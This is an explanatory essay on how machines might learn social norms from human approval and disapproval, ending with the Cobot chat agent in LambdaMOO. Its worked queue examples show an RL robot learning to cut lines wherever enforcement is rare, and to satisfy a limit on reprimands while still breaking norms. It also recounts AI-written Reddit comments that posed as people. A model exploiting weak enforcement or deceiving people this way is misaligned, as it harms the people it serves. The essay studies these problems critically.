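# Learning social norms from approval and disapproval, and the problem of trial and error among people

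## How approval and disapproval can teach a machine a norm

A machine that works among people has to behave appropriately as well as finish its task. A robot can reach a shop counter by pushing past everyone, and a chat program can give a correct answer in an insulting way. One way to teach such machines appropriate behaviour is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. People react to what the machine does, with approval counting as a reward and disapproval as a penalty, and over many encounters it learns to favour what they approve of. The wish to teach a machine roughly as one teaches a child is as old as the field, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing in 1950.

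This method depends on mistakes, because a machine learns that people object to an action by performing it or seeing someone else perform it. In a real shop or school, people have to put up with those mistakes. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) therefore objected to letting machines experiment in social settings at all. Their paper, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, also carefully describes what such a machine would have to learn.

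### What makes something a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, some action in some context. The instruction is a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and demand that others in the community follow it too. They call the first condition "prevalence" and the second "normative demand".

A norm differs from a habit or a preference because it carries a normative demand, meaning that people require it of each other. Imagine a hot beach where many people are queueing for ice cream and many others are eating it. A visitor who only counted how many people did each would see two popular activities. Only queueing is a norm, because people at the stand will hold it against you if you skip the line but won't care if you don't eat ice cream. *How we learn social norms*, a review of the psychology, says that people follow a social norm even when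 it conflicts with their own goals, because they think others expect it of them.

In this definition, Malle and colleagues deliberately leave out sanctions, meaning responses by members of a community that mark an action as a violation. They can imagine a community that upholds a norm without ever having to punish anyone, and they see no reason to call it less of a norm. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) instead call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. The disagreement matters for a machine that learns from sanctions, because on the second view sanctions are part of what makes behaviour normative.

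Norms also depend heavily on context. Leibo and colleagues give the example of loud speech, which is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people mentioned belonged to only one scene. They describe this as initial research, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The exceptions to a single norm are also complicated. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad and colleagues (2022) studied when people accept cutting in line. According to the summary in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), 403 people took part, and the scenarios included a diabetic customer in a deli who urgently needs sugar and someone who may have left a jacket in the bathroom. Awad and colleagues found that a simple rule allowing people to cut if they are not asking for the main service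 does not account for the variation in people's answers.

Normative demand comes in degrees. English has words for these degrees, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues report that people largely agree on their order. In their formal version, each action in each context gets a number between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for actions that are merely permitted. Demand and prevalence usually move together, but when a norm is fading, people may keep insisting on it after many of them have stopped complying. This matters in practice because norms do change, as Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.

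### What a newcomer has to go on

A newcomer has no list of local norms and has to learn them from evidence. Malle and colleagues sort this evidence into explicit instruction, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way to teach a norm. A sign at the ice-cream stand that reads "queue here" makes the norm clear, and its wording ("please" or "you must") shows how strongly people insist on it. But signs are rare, and people seldom state their norms aloud.

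Watching people is easier, and it shows how common a behaviour is. But it works poorly for learning prohibitions, because a person who obeys one usually does nothing visible. Customers who refrain from taking a stranger's ice cream look the same as customers who never thought of it. It is also hard to tell norms from desires by watching, which is the beach problem again. Uniformity helps somewhat, because people stand in line in much the same way but eat ice cream in many ways.

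Consequences help to tell the two apart. Everyone at the stand would rather order straight away, and people who give up something they want when they don't have to are probably following a norm. Behaviour that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door, also suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a machine has to work out what a person wanted and what they gave up, and Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this.

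Disapproval is the most informative of the four. If a customer snaps at someone who cuts in line, the cutter and every onlooker learn that cutting in is prohibited, and the sharpness of the remark indicates how strong the prohibition is. Approval is much less informative, because people save their praise for behaviour that goes beyond what the norm requires. They rarely compliment someone for standing in line, and they praise omissions even less often ("good job for not cheating on the test"). So a machine that relies on approval and disapproval will learn little about what it ought to do, and it will learn what it ought not to do only after someone has done it.

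People combine all of this evidence without much effort. Current AI systems do it badly, judging by the results of *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this test, a newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café, with a goal of its own and a hidden rule to discover. The rules are arbitrary, so a language model cannot simply recall them from its training. Some are odd queueing conventions, such as a line with a zigzag in it. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without any violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the norm, not following it.

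The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others commit violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong guess while other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted it, and revised the guess only when it incurred a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own mistakes.

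### Learning from reward

A robot that fetches ice cream can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation as the robot registers it, including where it stands, how long the line is, and who is nearby. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as joining the end of the line or stepping in at the front. After each action, the robot receives a number called a *reward* and enters a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, usually given as a probability for each action.

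The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, and the next reward alone is a bad guide to that. An action may pay nothing now and a lot later. So the learner keeps an estimate of each action's *value*, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then carries on with its policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

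Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, and $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards that follow. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

The robot does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms that Najar and Chetouani describe, after every action the learner moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it just received plus the best value it expects from the new state. Suppose the estimate for an action is 0, the action earns 1 and ends the episode, and the learner moves a tenth of the way each time. The estimate rises to 0.1 after the first reward, to 0.19 after the second, and continues towards 1.

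A learner that always picks the action it currently rates highest can get stuck, because it never finds out whether some neglected action is better. To avoid this, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. This is harmless in a simulated board game, but a learner that acts randomly at a real ice-cream stand will sometimes shove in front of a family.

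### Turning a frown into a number

To teach a norm this way, someone has to turn people's reactions into reward. Li and colleagues do it in the simplest way available:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward the newcomer receives for pursuing its own goal. $\omega$ equals 1 if the newcomer's action has just drawn a sanction and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a sanction lowers the reward. The newcomer can always break the rule, because nothing in the environment physically stops it, but it is penalized for doing so. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) face a similar trade-off, since they need a policy that avoids provoking the others' disapproval to get a high reward.

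In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens describes robots that learn from human teachers by adding the person's signal to the reward from the environment. He warns against taking that sum too literally, because people who teach robots use praise to judge what the robot has just done, to encourage what it is about to do, and to direct its attention. A robot that treats every smile as a reward for its last action will credit the wrong actions. Broekens lists alternatives, such as treating the person's signal as an estimate of an action's long-run value, and says it is unclear which works best.

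Even a clean signal carries limited information. Najar and Chetouani distinguish evaluative feedback, which judges what the learner did, from corrective feedback, which also conveys what it should have done instead. "That was rude" is evaluative, while "The end of the line is over there" is corrective and much more useful to a robot that could still try twenty other wrong actions. The formula above represents only evaluative feedback.

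Leibo and colleagues object to the whole translation. In their account, a sanction is a message to everyone who sees or hears of it. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister feels nothing, but your friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers. Their point applies fairly directly to NormGym's formula, because the newcomer can see the sanctions that fall on others, but only the sanctions it receives itself count toward its reward.

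Penalties can also teach the wrong lesson. Besides the language models, Li and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch, a separate one for each of 50 norms, for a million steps each. One type of learner completed every task when it wasn't penalized for violations and collisions. With the penalties, it reached about 11% of its goals and finished without a violation in only 8% of episodes. The repeated penalties may have taught it to avoid wrong moves by doing very little.

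### A robot in a queue

In this invented example, a robot fetches ice cream many times a day. It gets a reward of 1 if it cuts the queue, because it returns quickly, and 0.6 if it waits its turn. A reprimand subtracts 2 from its reward, so $\lambda = 2$. Someone reprimands the robot with probability $p$ when it cuts. No trip affects later ones, so there are no later rewards to add up.

Queueing is worth 0.6 every time. Cutting is worth 1 with probability $1-p$ and $1-2=-1$ with probability $p$, which averages out at

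$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1-2p.$$

The robot learns to queue if $1-2p$ is less than 0.6, that is, if $p$ is greater than 0.2. It therefore learns to queue if people reprimand one cut in four, but learns to cut if they reprimand only one in ten. By the standards of reinforcement learning, it has learned correctly in both cases. The community's demand that everyone queue affects the calculation only through the rate at which people reprimand cuts.

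In NormGym $p$ is 1, so every violation brings an immediate and public sanction. People are much more lenient. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008) describes how the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent assistants into 129 queues around New York. Each assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said neutrally, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and left when someone objected, or after a minute. Someone reacted in only about half of the queues, even counting dirty looks, and physically ejected the intruder in about 10%. With $p = 0.5$ the invented robot learns to queue, but it has to notice the dirty looks. If it detects only a third of the reactions, the rate that reaches its reward is about 0.17, and it learns to cut.

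Littering gives a lower rate still. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, had actors drop litter in front of lone passengers at two railway stations in Cologne, 404 times in all. Sometimes the litter was an empty coffee cup and sometimes a large bag of rubbish. Passengers in a separate survey judged the bag to be the worse violation and thought that it deserved the stronger reprimand. On the platform, bystanders reprimanded 14.85% of the cup-droppers and 14.36% of the bag-droppers, and with about the same intensity. Put 0.146 into the queue example and cutting is worth about 0.71, comfortably more than queueing. (The offenders in both experiments were people. Bystanders might well be bolder with a robot, or more indulgent.)

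So the reactions did not reflect the grades of normative demand that Malle and colleagues hoped a learner could infer from their intensity. Fear seems to be part of the explanation. Among surveyed passengers who said they would be bothered but would keep quiet, 53.7% gave fear of retaliation as the reason in the case of the cup, and 67% in the case of the bag. Some disapproval may also never reach the offender. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports of everyday violations from 257 people. Confrontation was more likely when the violation had directly hurt the person reporting it or when that person had more power, while severe violations made gossip more likely. Gossip is a sanction too, but a robot that learns only from direct reactions won't detect it.

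The evidence is mixed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural architecture of social punishment*, asked people to imagine a line for cinema tickets and rate how likely they were to stop a queue-jumper. Their willingness rose with the number of people the intruder had passed, their own distance from the front, and the scarcity of tickets. But in a survey of U2 fans summarised by the British Psychological Society, fans said their own place in line made no difference to how they would react. Both studies rely on what people say they would do, and the Cologne result gives some reason to distrust such answers.

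If Zhu and colleagues are right, though, $p$ differs from one state to the next, and a learner that can tell the states apart will fit its policy to each of them. The robot would learn to cut in near the back, where it passes few people, and to do so when plenty of ice cream is left. If a stern attendant were on duty in the mornings, the robot would queue in the mornings. These habits closely follow the pattern of enforcement, but none is the norm that the people in line would state if asked.

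A designer could raise the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, the robot queues as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.04. That helps with this queue, but the higher weight also multiplies every mistaken or ill-tempered reprimand, and it makes the robot less likely to cut the line when it should, such as when the diabetic customer has sent it for sugar. If nobody ever objects, no weight is large enough to make the robot queue.

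The gap also remains if we change the definition of a norm. For Malle and colleagues, the norm at the stand exists because people follow it and demand that others do too, however they respond to violations. For Leibo and colleagues, it exists because people share a convention of sanctioning violations, even if they speak up only one time in seven. Under both definitions, a robot that cuts at $p = 0.15$ is breaking a norm.

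Malle and colleagues describe the underlying problem as one of representation. In their sense, an agent has a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands it, and complies with the norm only if it acts for that reason. A reinforcement learner stores only a higher value for one action than for another. It cannot distinguish a norm from a habit or mere convenience, or recognise that two norms conflict. Language models have since partly changed this, as those in NormGym write down the rule they have inferred as they go. The robot in the queue has no such statement of the rule. If the customers get used to its cutting and stop complaining, $p$ falls, and the robot's next few exploratory cuts will start to shift its estimates back towards cutting, even though the customers' views about queues haven't changed.

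## The argument against trial and error among people

The robot at the ice-cream stand finds out about queueing by cutting in front of people. Even if it ended up with exactly the right rule, the customers might object to how it got there. Malle and colleagues object on their behalf, in a passage of only a few sentences. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If trustworthy members of a community give a machine feedback, it could learn which actions are appropriate in particular contexts.
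2. To learn a prohibition this way, the machine has to violate it or see someone else violate it.
3. We would not want machines to "experiment" like this in social environments.
4. The machine could practise in a virtual world instead, but creating that world may be as hard as building the norms into the machine from the start.

They conclude that designers should build in a starting set of norms and let the machine learn further norms on top of it.

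The first step concedes a lot by granting that approval and disapproval can produce appropriate behaviour. Malle and colleagues include the word "trustworthy" because they expect some people to corrupt a learning machine on purpose. The fourth step is a guess, and they estimate neither of the two costs it compares. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, where they largely count on readers to share their reaction. Many will, but the reaction alone doesn't establish whether the objection covers a robot that cuts one line at the beach as well as one that wanders into hospital rooms.

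### Reasons for the objection

Malle and colleagues briefly give two reasons against trial and error. One is that learning by committing violations does harm, though they don't say to whom or how much. The other is that people express disapproval less often in societies with high norm compliance, the very societies where one would want to "raise" a machine.

People in orderly societies may express little disapproval because they see few violations. In that case, the machine can't learn much from other people's violations, but its own might draw as many reprimands as anywhere else. Or people in these societies may be less inclined to speak up when they see a violation, so the machine has to commit more violations to learn each norm. Malle and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

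Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give further reasons in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a review of learning systems that interact with people, such as health apps and tutoring programs. They were not writing about norms, but they say that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits how much such a system can explore. In one of their examples, an app learns when to send health prompts to someone's phone. A user who gets badly timed prompts can delete the app, and the system then learns nothing more from that user. At the ice-cream stand, the customers who most resent a queue-jumping robot might go elsewhere. The more tolerant customers would remain, so the reprimand rate would fall and the robot's reward would rise, even though it was cutting in as often as before.

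Consent and irreversible harm are central concerns in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing it is then an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. He draws on the ethics of medical research to propose 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. These include that the people affected should know about the experiment, be able to influence it, and be able to withdraw. The experiment should also exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly benefit from the technology. Any harm should be reversible or compensated.

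A robot that explores at a public stand does not meet several of these conditions unless its owner takes precautions. The customers don't know it is experimenting, and they can withdraw only by giving up their place in line.

But van de Poel agrees only partly with Malle and colleagues, because he defends trial and error. He argues that nobody can foresee all the social effects of a new technology, so the responsible course is to introduce it gradually, monitor the effects and correct what goes wrong. Built-in norms and simulated worlds both depend on foresight, so by his reasoning they will miss some effects that appear only among people.

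His first condition is that there are no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge. This creates some tension between the third and fourth steps of the 2019 argument. If designers can reasonably build in the norms, it is hard to justify letting a robot learn them by shoving customers. But if they can't, and a simulated world is just as hard to build, a careful experiment among people becomes easier to defend because the alternatives are poor.

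### How many mistakes it would take

A rough calculation shows what "costly" could mean. In this invented example, a robot works in 50 contexts, and each has 8 prohibitions that the robot doesn't know. It needs to notice 3 reprimands before it reliably avoids an action. People reprimand one violation in four, the robot notices every reprimand, and nothing it learns in one context helps in another. The expected number of violations is

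$$V = C \times K \times \frac{m}{p} = 50 \times 8 \times \frac{3}{1/4} = 4{,}800,$$

where $C$ is the number of contexts, $K$ the number of prohibitions in each, $m$ the number of reprimands needed and $p$ the probability of a reprimand. The robot violates each of the 400 prohibitions 12 times on average.

The total is sensitive to $p$. If people reacted as often as they did in Milgram's New York queues, about half the time, the robot would need 2,400 violations. At the Cologne rate of about 14.6%, it would need about 8,200. A robot that missed half of the reprimands would need twice as many violations.

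The total is even more sensitive to how much the robot can transfer from one context to another. If the same 8 prohibitions held in all 50 contexts, and the robot recognised this, it would need only 96 violations. It probably could not rely on this, since 95% of the prescriptions in Malle and colleagues' research belonged to only one scene. If prohibitions were equally specific, and the robot could skip one in twenty because it had already learned that prohibition elsewhere, the total would fall only to 4,560.

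That assumption is doubtful because the finding concerns what people should do in a scene, and prohibitions plausibly apply across more scenes. "Don't take other people's things" holds in a board room and on a jogging path, and it is so obvious that someone describing either place might not mention it. Malle and colleagues also consider that people may attach some norms to objects, such as someone else's phone, rather than to a whole scene. A robot that learned to leave other people's phones alone in one room would then not have to learn it again in the next. So 4,800 is probably too high for a learner that generalises well.

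Eight prohibitions per context, on the other hand, is a reasonable assumption. When Malle and colleagues collected the top eight norms for various scenes (prescriptions and prohibitions together), prevalence ranged from 94% for the most common norm to 21% for the eighth. Most people would agree on a handful of norms for a scene and agree less on a larger number of others. The calculation also leaves out prescriptions, which the robot would have to learn from rare praise, and all the exceptions to the norms.

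### Putting a limit on the mistakes

An engineer might respond by letting the robot learn but limiting the harm it may do. Constrained reinforcement learning is a way to do this. Each action brings a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

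The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within the limit. A common training procedure subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward, raises $\lambda$ while costs exceed the limit, and lowers it when they fall below. The designer chooses the limit and the procedure finds $\lambda$, which the designer had to choose by hand in the earlier queue example.

In the queue example, the robot still earns 1 for cutting and 0.6 for waiting. If it cuts on a fraction $q$ of its trips, it earns $0.6 + 0.4q$ per trip on average, so without a limit it would always cut. Now suppose each cut has a cost of 1 and the designer allows an average cost of 0.01 per trip. The robot will then cut on at most one trip in a hundred, even if no customer complains.

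This solves the problem of rare reprimands, but only because the designer programmed in the norm the robot was supposed to learn, as a penalty of 1 for cutting the queue.

The designer could instead set the cost to 1 for each reprimand and 0 otherwise. The average cost per trip is then $qp$. With $p = 0.25$ and the same limit of 0.01, the robot may cut on 4% of its trips. If customers reprimand only one cut in a hundred, it may cut on every trip. The limit now applies to reprimands, so the robot can satisfy it while breaking norms that people rarely enforce.

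The constraint applies to the policy that training should produce, so a learner can exceed the limit many times before training ends. Some methods keep to the limit during training as well, but they need prior knowledge, such as a policy that is already safe or a good estimate of which actions are violations. A designer could also ration violations, but at one a day the robot in the example would take about 13 years to reach its 4,800.

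The method works well for limiting harms that a designer can describe without knowing the local norms. For example, a robot should not strike anyone with more than a certain force or drive faster than walking pace in a crowd, whether it is in a boardroom or on a beach. A robot with these limits will still offend people, but it is much less likely to injure them.

### Children and trivial mistakes

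Children also learn norms by breaking them, and they do so among people rather than in a simulator. Malle and colleagues make the comparison themselves. They write that bad teachers are as much a problem for children as for robots, and that we have to trust communities to make up for them and find ways to correct a machine's missteps. They therefore accept some missteps among people. Their objection makes most sense as an objection to machines that start with no norms and have to discover them all by experiment.

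Unlike the robot in the example, children readily infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three, according to Malle and colleagues. A child who sees everyone in the cafeteria return their trays doesn't need three reprimands to learn to do the same. The language models in NormGym, by contrast, learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

People also have reasons to tolerate a child's mistakes that don't apply to a robot. Children can't be raised without letting them make mistakes, so van de Poel's first condition is met. A parent is also usually nearby to apologise and to stop the child from doing it again. When a robot shoves someone at a counter, it may be unclear whether its owner, its manufacturer or the person who sent it for ice cream should apologise and prevent a repeat. Van de Poel also requires such responsibilities to be clearly distributed.

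Robots have one advantage over children, who each have to learn not to cut in line. A thousand robots can run the same policy, so 4,800 violations might be enough for all of them. But copying a policy also copies its errors, and because norms change, the robots would have to do part of the learning again. Gazi and colleagues treat this kind of change as one of the two main obstacles to reinforcement learning with people.

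Another reply is that most of the mistakes would be trivial. If each of the 4,800 violations wasted half a minute of someone's time, the total would be 40 hours, spread over perhaps thousands of people. A town might well accept that in return for a useful robot.

However, the robot can't distinguish trivial mistakes from grave ones in advance. Suppose that only 4 of the 400 prohibitions are grave, and that one of them forbids a nursing-home robot to repeat a resident's diagnosis to visitors. At 12 violations per prohibition, the robot commits 48 grave violations while it learns, including 12 disclosures of a diagnosis, which visitors still remember after the robot is reprimanded.

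People might reprimand grave violations more often, which would reduce the number the robot commits before it learns. Malle and colleagues cite research in which the perceived deviance of a violation strongly predicted how likely people were to express disapproval, but the littering experiment in Cologne found no such effect. Even if somebody objected every time, the robot would still disclose the diagnosis three times before it received the three reprimands it needs. The designer should forbid such disclosures from the start, but that again means building in a norm, and it works only for the grave mistakes the designer anticipates.

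### What consent can cover

The best reply to the 2019 argument is probably that people can agree to risks that nobody may impose on them. Learning systems already experiment on consenting people. The health apps that Gazi and colleagues describe have gone through clinical trials, where the system chose, for instance, whether to send a notification. Participants in such a trial know roughly what could go wrong, because the system has only a few actions to choose from.

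Valid consent is harder to get for a robot that is learning manners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent has to be sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. Some nursing home residents may lack the capacity to consent. A nurse whose employer has bought the robot may not feel free to refuse. And the developer can't fully inform anyone, because the robot is there to find out which of its actions people object to.

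Van de Poel similarly argues that, for experimental technology in general, the information a rational person would want sometimes doesn't exist. He adds that requiring individual consent gives everyone affected a veto, however large the benefits to others. At a public ice-cream stand, one unwilling customer could end the training for the day. An earlier proposal in engineering ethics was to let a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel replies that the veto remains if the group has to be unanimous, and he doubts that a majority decision is still informed consent. He proposes instead that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that individuals have the right to influence it and withdraw from it. In the nursing home, a residents' council could approve the robot, and each resident could still keep it out of their own room.

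The European Union's AI Act requires consent in a fairly narrow range of cases. Article 60 lets developers test "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions outside officially supervised test schemes. They must follow a plan that states, among other things, which population the test covers, where it takes place and how long it lasts. Because these tests can affect individuals, Recital 141 calls for guarantees that include asking people for informed consent to participate. Article 61 sets the terms of that consent.

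Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, which was the Act's original general date of application, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not these two articles. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the amended rules on testing.

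These rules would probably not protect the customers at the ice-cream stand. High-risk systems include those used in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and safety components in certain regulated products. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, and this seems to cover how a robot behaves in a queue. For AI that is a safety component in machinery, each member state now decides whether to allow real-world tests, under a plan that the developer agrees with the authorities.

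Article 60 also covers only testing before a product goes on the market, so it does not apply to a robot that continues to learn after its sale. Consent "to participate in testing" fits a resident who has signed up for a trial much better than a visitor who happens to meet the robot in the corridor.

One case shows how people can react when researchers experiment on them without asking. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without disclosing it. Some accounts had posed as people with painful histories, including a rape survivor. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were, not to teach a machine manners from people's reactions.

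According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission considered the risks minimal. The moderators still complained that forum members had not come there to take part in an experiment. Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The low risk of harm did not satisfy the people involved, so "most mistakes are trivial" is at best a partial answer to the objection.

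The researchers argued that the test would not have been realistic if people had known about it. A developer of a learning robot could make a similar argument, since customers who know they are training a robot may treat it differently. But this developer has less reason for secrecy. The robot's main problem is that people seldom speak up, and they may be more willing to do so if they know a reprimand will change how the robot behaves.

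### Where the objection is strong and where it is weak

The objection is strong against a machine that starts with no norms, moves between many contexts, and learns among people who have not agreed to teach it. It is stronger still if the machine can take irreversible actions, or if people rarely show their disapproval. A general-purpose robot in a hospital would fit most of this description. Even if the patients consented, their visitors would not have, and the robot could spread private information before anyone corrected it.

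A robot needs far fewer violations in a narrower setting. Malle and colleagues mention a robot that clears tables in a cafeteria as an example of a machine with few contexts. If it has 3 contexts with 8 prohibitions each, and the other assumptions are unchanged, it needs 288 violations. If the staff agree to train it and reprimand every violation, $p$ rises to 1 and the number falls to 72. If the designer also builds in 20 of the 24 prohibitions, including all the grave ones, the robot has to learn only 4 by trial and error, which takes 12 violations. A sign at the door could tell diners that the robot is being trained, and those who don't want to take part could sit in a separate area.

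Trial and error can also do comparatively little harm in online communities, at least when members know that they are dealing with a program and can ignore it. One such community trained the chat agent Cobot in 2000.

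## Cobot, a chat agent trained by an online community in 2000

Cobot was a program that chatted with people in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. In May 2000, its designers gave it a short list of actions it could take unprompted and let users train it by rewarding or punishing them. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe this as perhaps the first successful application of reinforcement learning in such a complex online community. It was also the kind of experiment Malle and colleagues would later object to, because Cobot tried out its actions on people who had mostly come to talk to each other.

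### The Living Room

Pavel Curtis of the research laboratory Xerox PARC founded LambdaMOO in 1990. It takes the form of a mansion, and each room has its own chat channel. Users can speak, or they can use a verb such as "hug" or "comfort", which shows everyone in the room a line of text describing the action. Users write most of these verbs themselves. At the time of the experiment there were about 5,000 active accounts, and many users had known each other for years. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held five to twenty people.

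Cobot arrived in September 1999 and at first did almost nothing. Then its designers let it answer questions about who interacted with whom, such as "who acts like me". The number of events in the room that involved someone addressing Cobot rose from about 3 in every 1,000 to more than 50, over twice as many as for the next most popular character. Cobot could also make conversation, partly by repeating sentences from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto. It was already popular when the reinforcement learning began.

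Cobot also learned some manners by watching. When a user hugged it, it could look up how other people had responded to that user's hugs and do the same. It kept separate records for each user, which mattered for verbs like "zap", a simulated static shock, because some users zapped people as a friendly greeting and others did it to show extreme displeasure. Imitation helped Cobot respond properly without first making mistakes, but it only covered responses. The designers also wanted Cobot to start conversations, so they used reinforcement learning for that.

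### Nine actions and two commands

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- say nothing;
- start a topic, by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports, announcing that it wanted to discuss politics, or quoting a sentence from the sports or the political section of the *Boston Globe* (four actions);
- start a "roll call", using either a noun or a verb phrase from someone's recent remark (two actions);
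- comment on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two users whom it had never seen interact.

Roll calls were a popular word game in LambdaMOO. Someone might announce a roll call for people tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who felt the same would join in.

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Cobot also counted some ordinary verbs as feedback, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval. People often used these verbs playfully, so it seems sensible that they had less weight than the explicit commands.

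Cobot credited all feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken last. This caused some errors, because Cobot still answered people in its old way between these actions and didn't tell them which remarks were part of the learning. If someone spanked it for quoting the manifesto at them, the punishment counted against whatever it had last said unprompted.

Cobot could, in principle, learn to be quiet, because one of its actions was to say nothing. But people rarely praise omissions, as Malle and colleagues point out, and it's hard to notice when a program could have spoken but didn't. A user who wanted a quieter Cobot would probably have had to punish the other eight actions one by one.

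### A separate policy for each user

Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone, rather than a single policy from everybody's feedback, which would have been the simplest design. Cobot chose each action by mixing the policies of the users in the room.

They did this partly because users had different tastes, so the best action depended heavily on who was there. A single learner could have learned this, but only with far more data than Cobot had. About 250 users could each be present or absent, which makes $2^{250}$ possible combinations, and Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month. It also had to learn quickly, because users would lose interest in training it if they saw no effect. The designers also expected a few people to give an enormous amount of feedback, and they didn't want those people to decide how Cobot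 behaved towards everyone else.

Each user's policy could depend on how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, what sort of verbs people had been using, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had been a roll call recently. For each of these features, Cobot stored a number for each action, and a positive number made that action more likely.

Mixing policies also avoids having to compare one person's rewards with another's. For the method, the Cobot papers refer to work by one of the designers, Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. He imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes, where each resident has a dial for giving it feedback. A resident who habitually turns the dial twice as far as the others shouldn't get twice as much control. Shelton therefore gives everyone present an equal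 say. In its simplest form, the mixed policy is an average:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people present and $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that person $i$'s policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$.

Averaging people's ideal policies can work badly when an action is rewarded only as part of a sequence. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent can walk around a loop on the left or one on the right. One person rewards it for completing the left loop, and the other for completing the right. If the agent averages their ideal policies, it picks a direction at random at almost every step and spends most of its time in the middle. If it adds up their rewards instead, it has no reason to leave whichever loop it starts on, so it never completes the loop that the other person rewards.

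Shelton's full method lets people concentrate their votes on the situations they care about most, and sets the votes so that nobody can gain by lying about their rewards. In the simulation, the agent randomly picks a side at the junction, completes that loop, and returns to choose again. Cobot's problem was easier in this respect, because a roll call or a remark about sports takes only one line.

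### What Cobot learned

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the agent took 63,123 actions between 10 May and 10 October 2000, or about one every three and a half minutes. Only 3,171 of them, about 5%, drew any reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more.

For the vast majority of these users, the policy stayed close to random. Twenty pieces of feedback spread over nine actions is about two per action, too few to distinguish a preference from chance. Many of these users may also not have had a strong preference.

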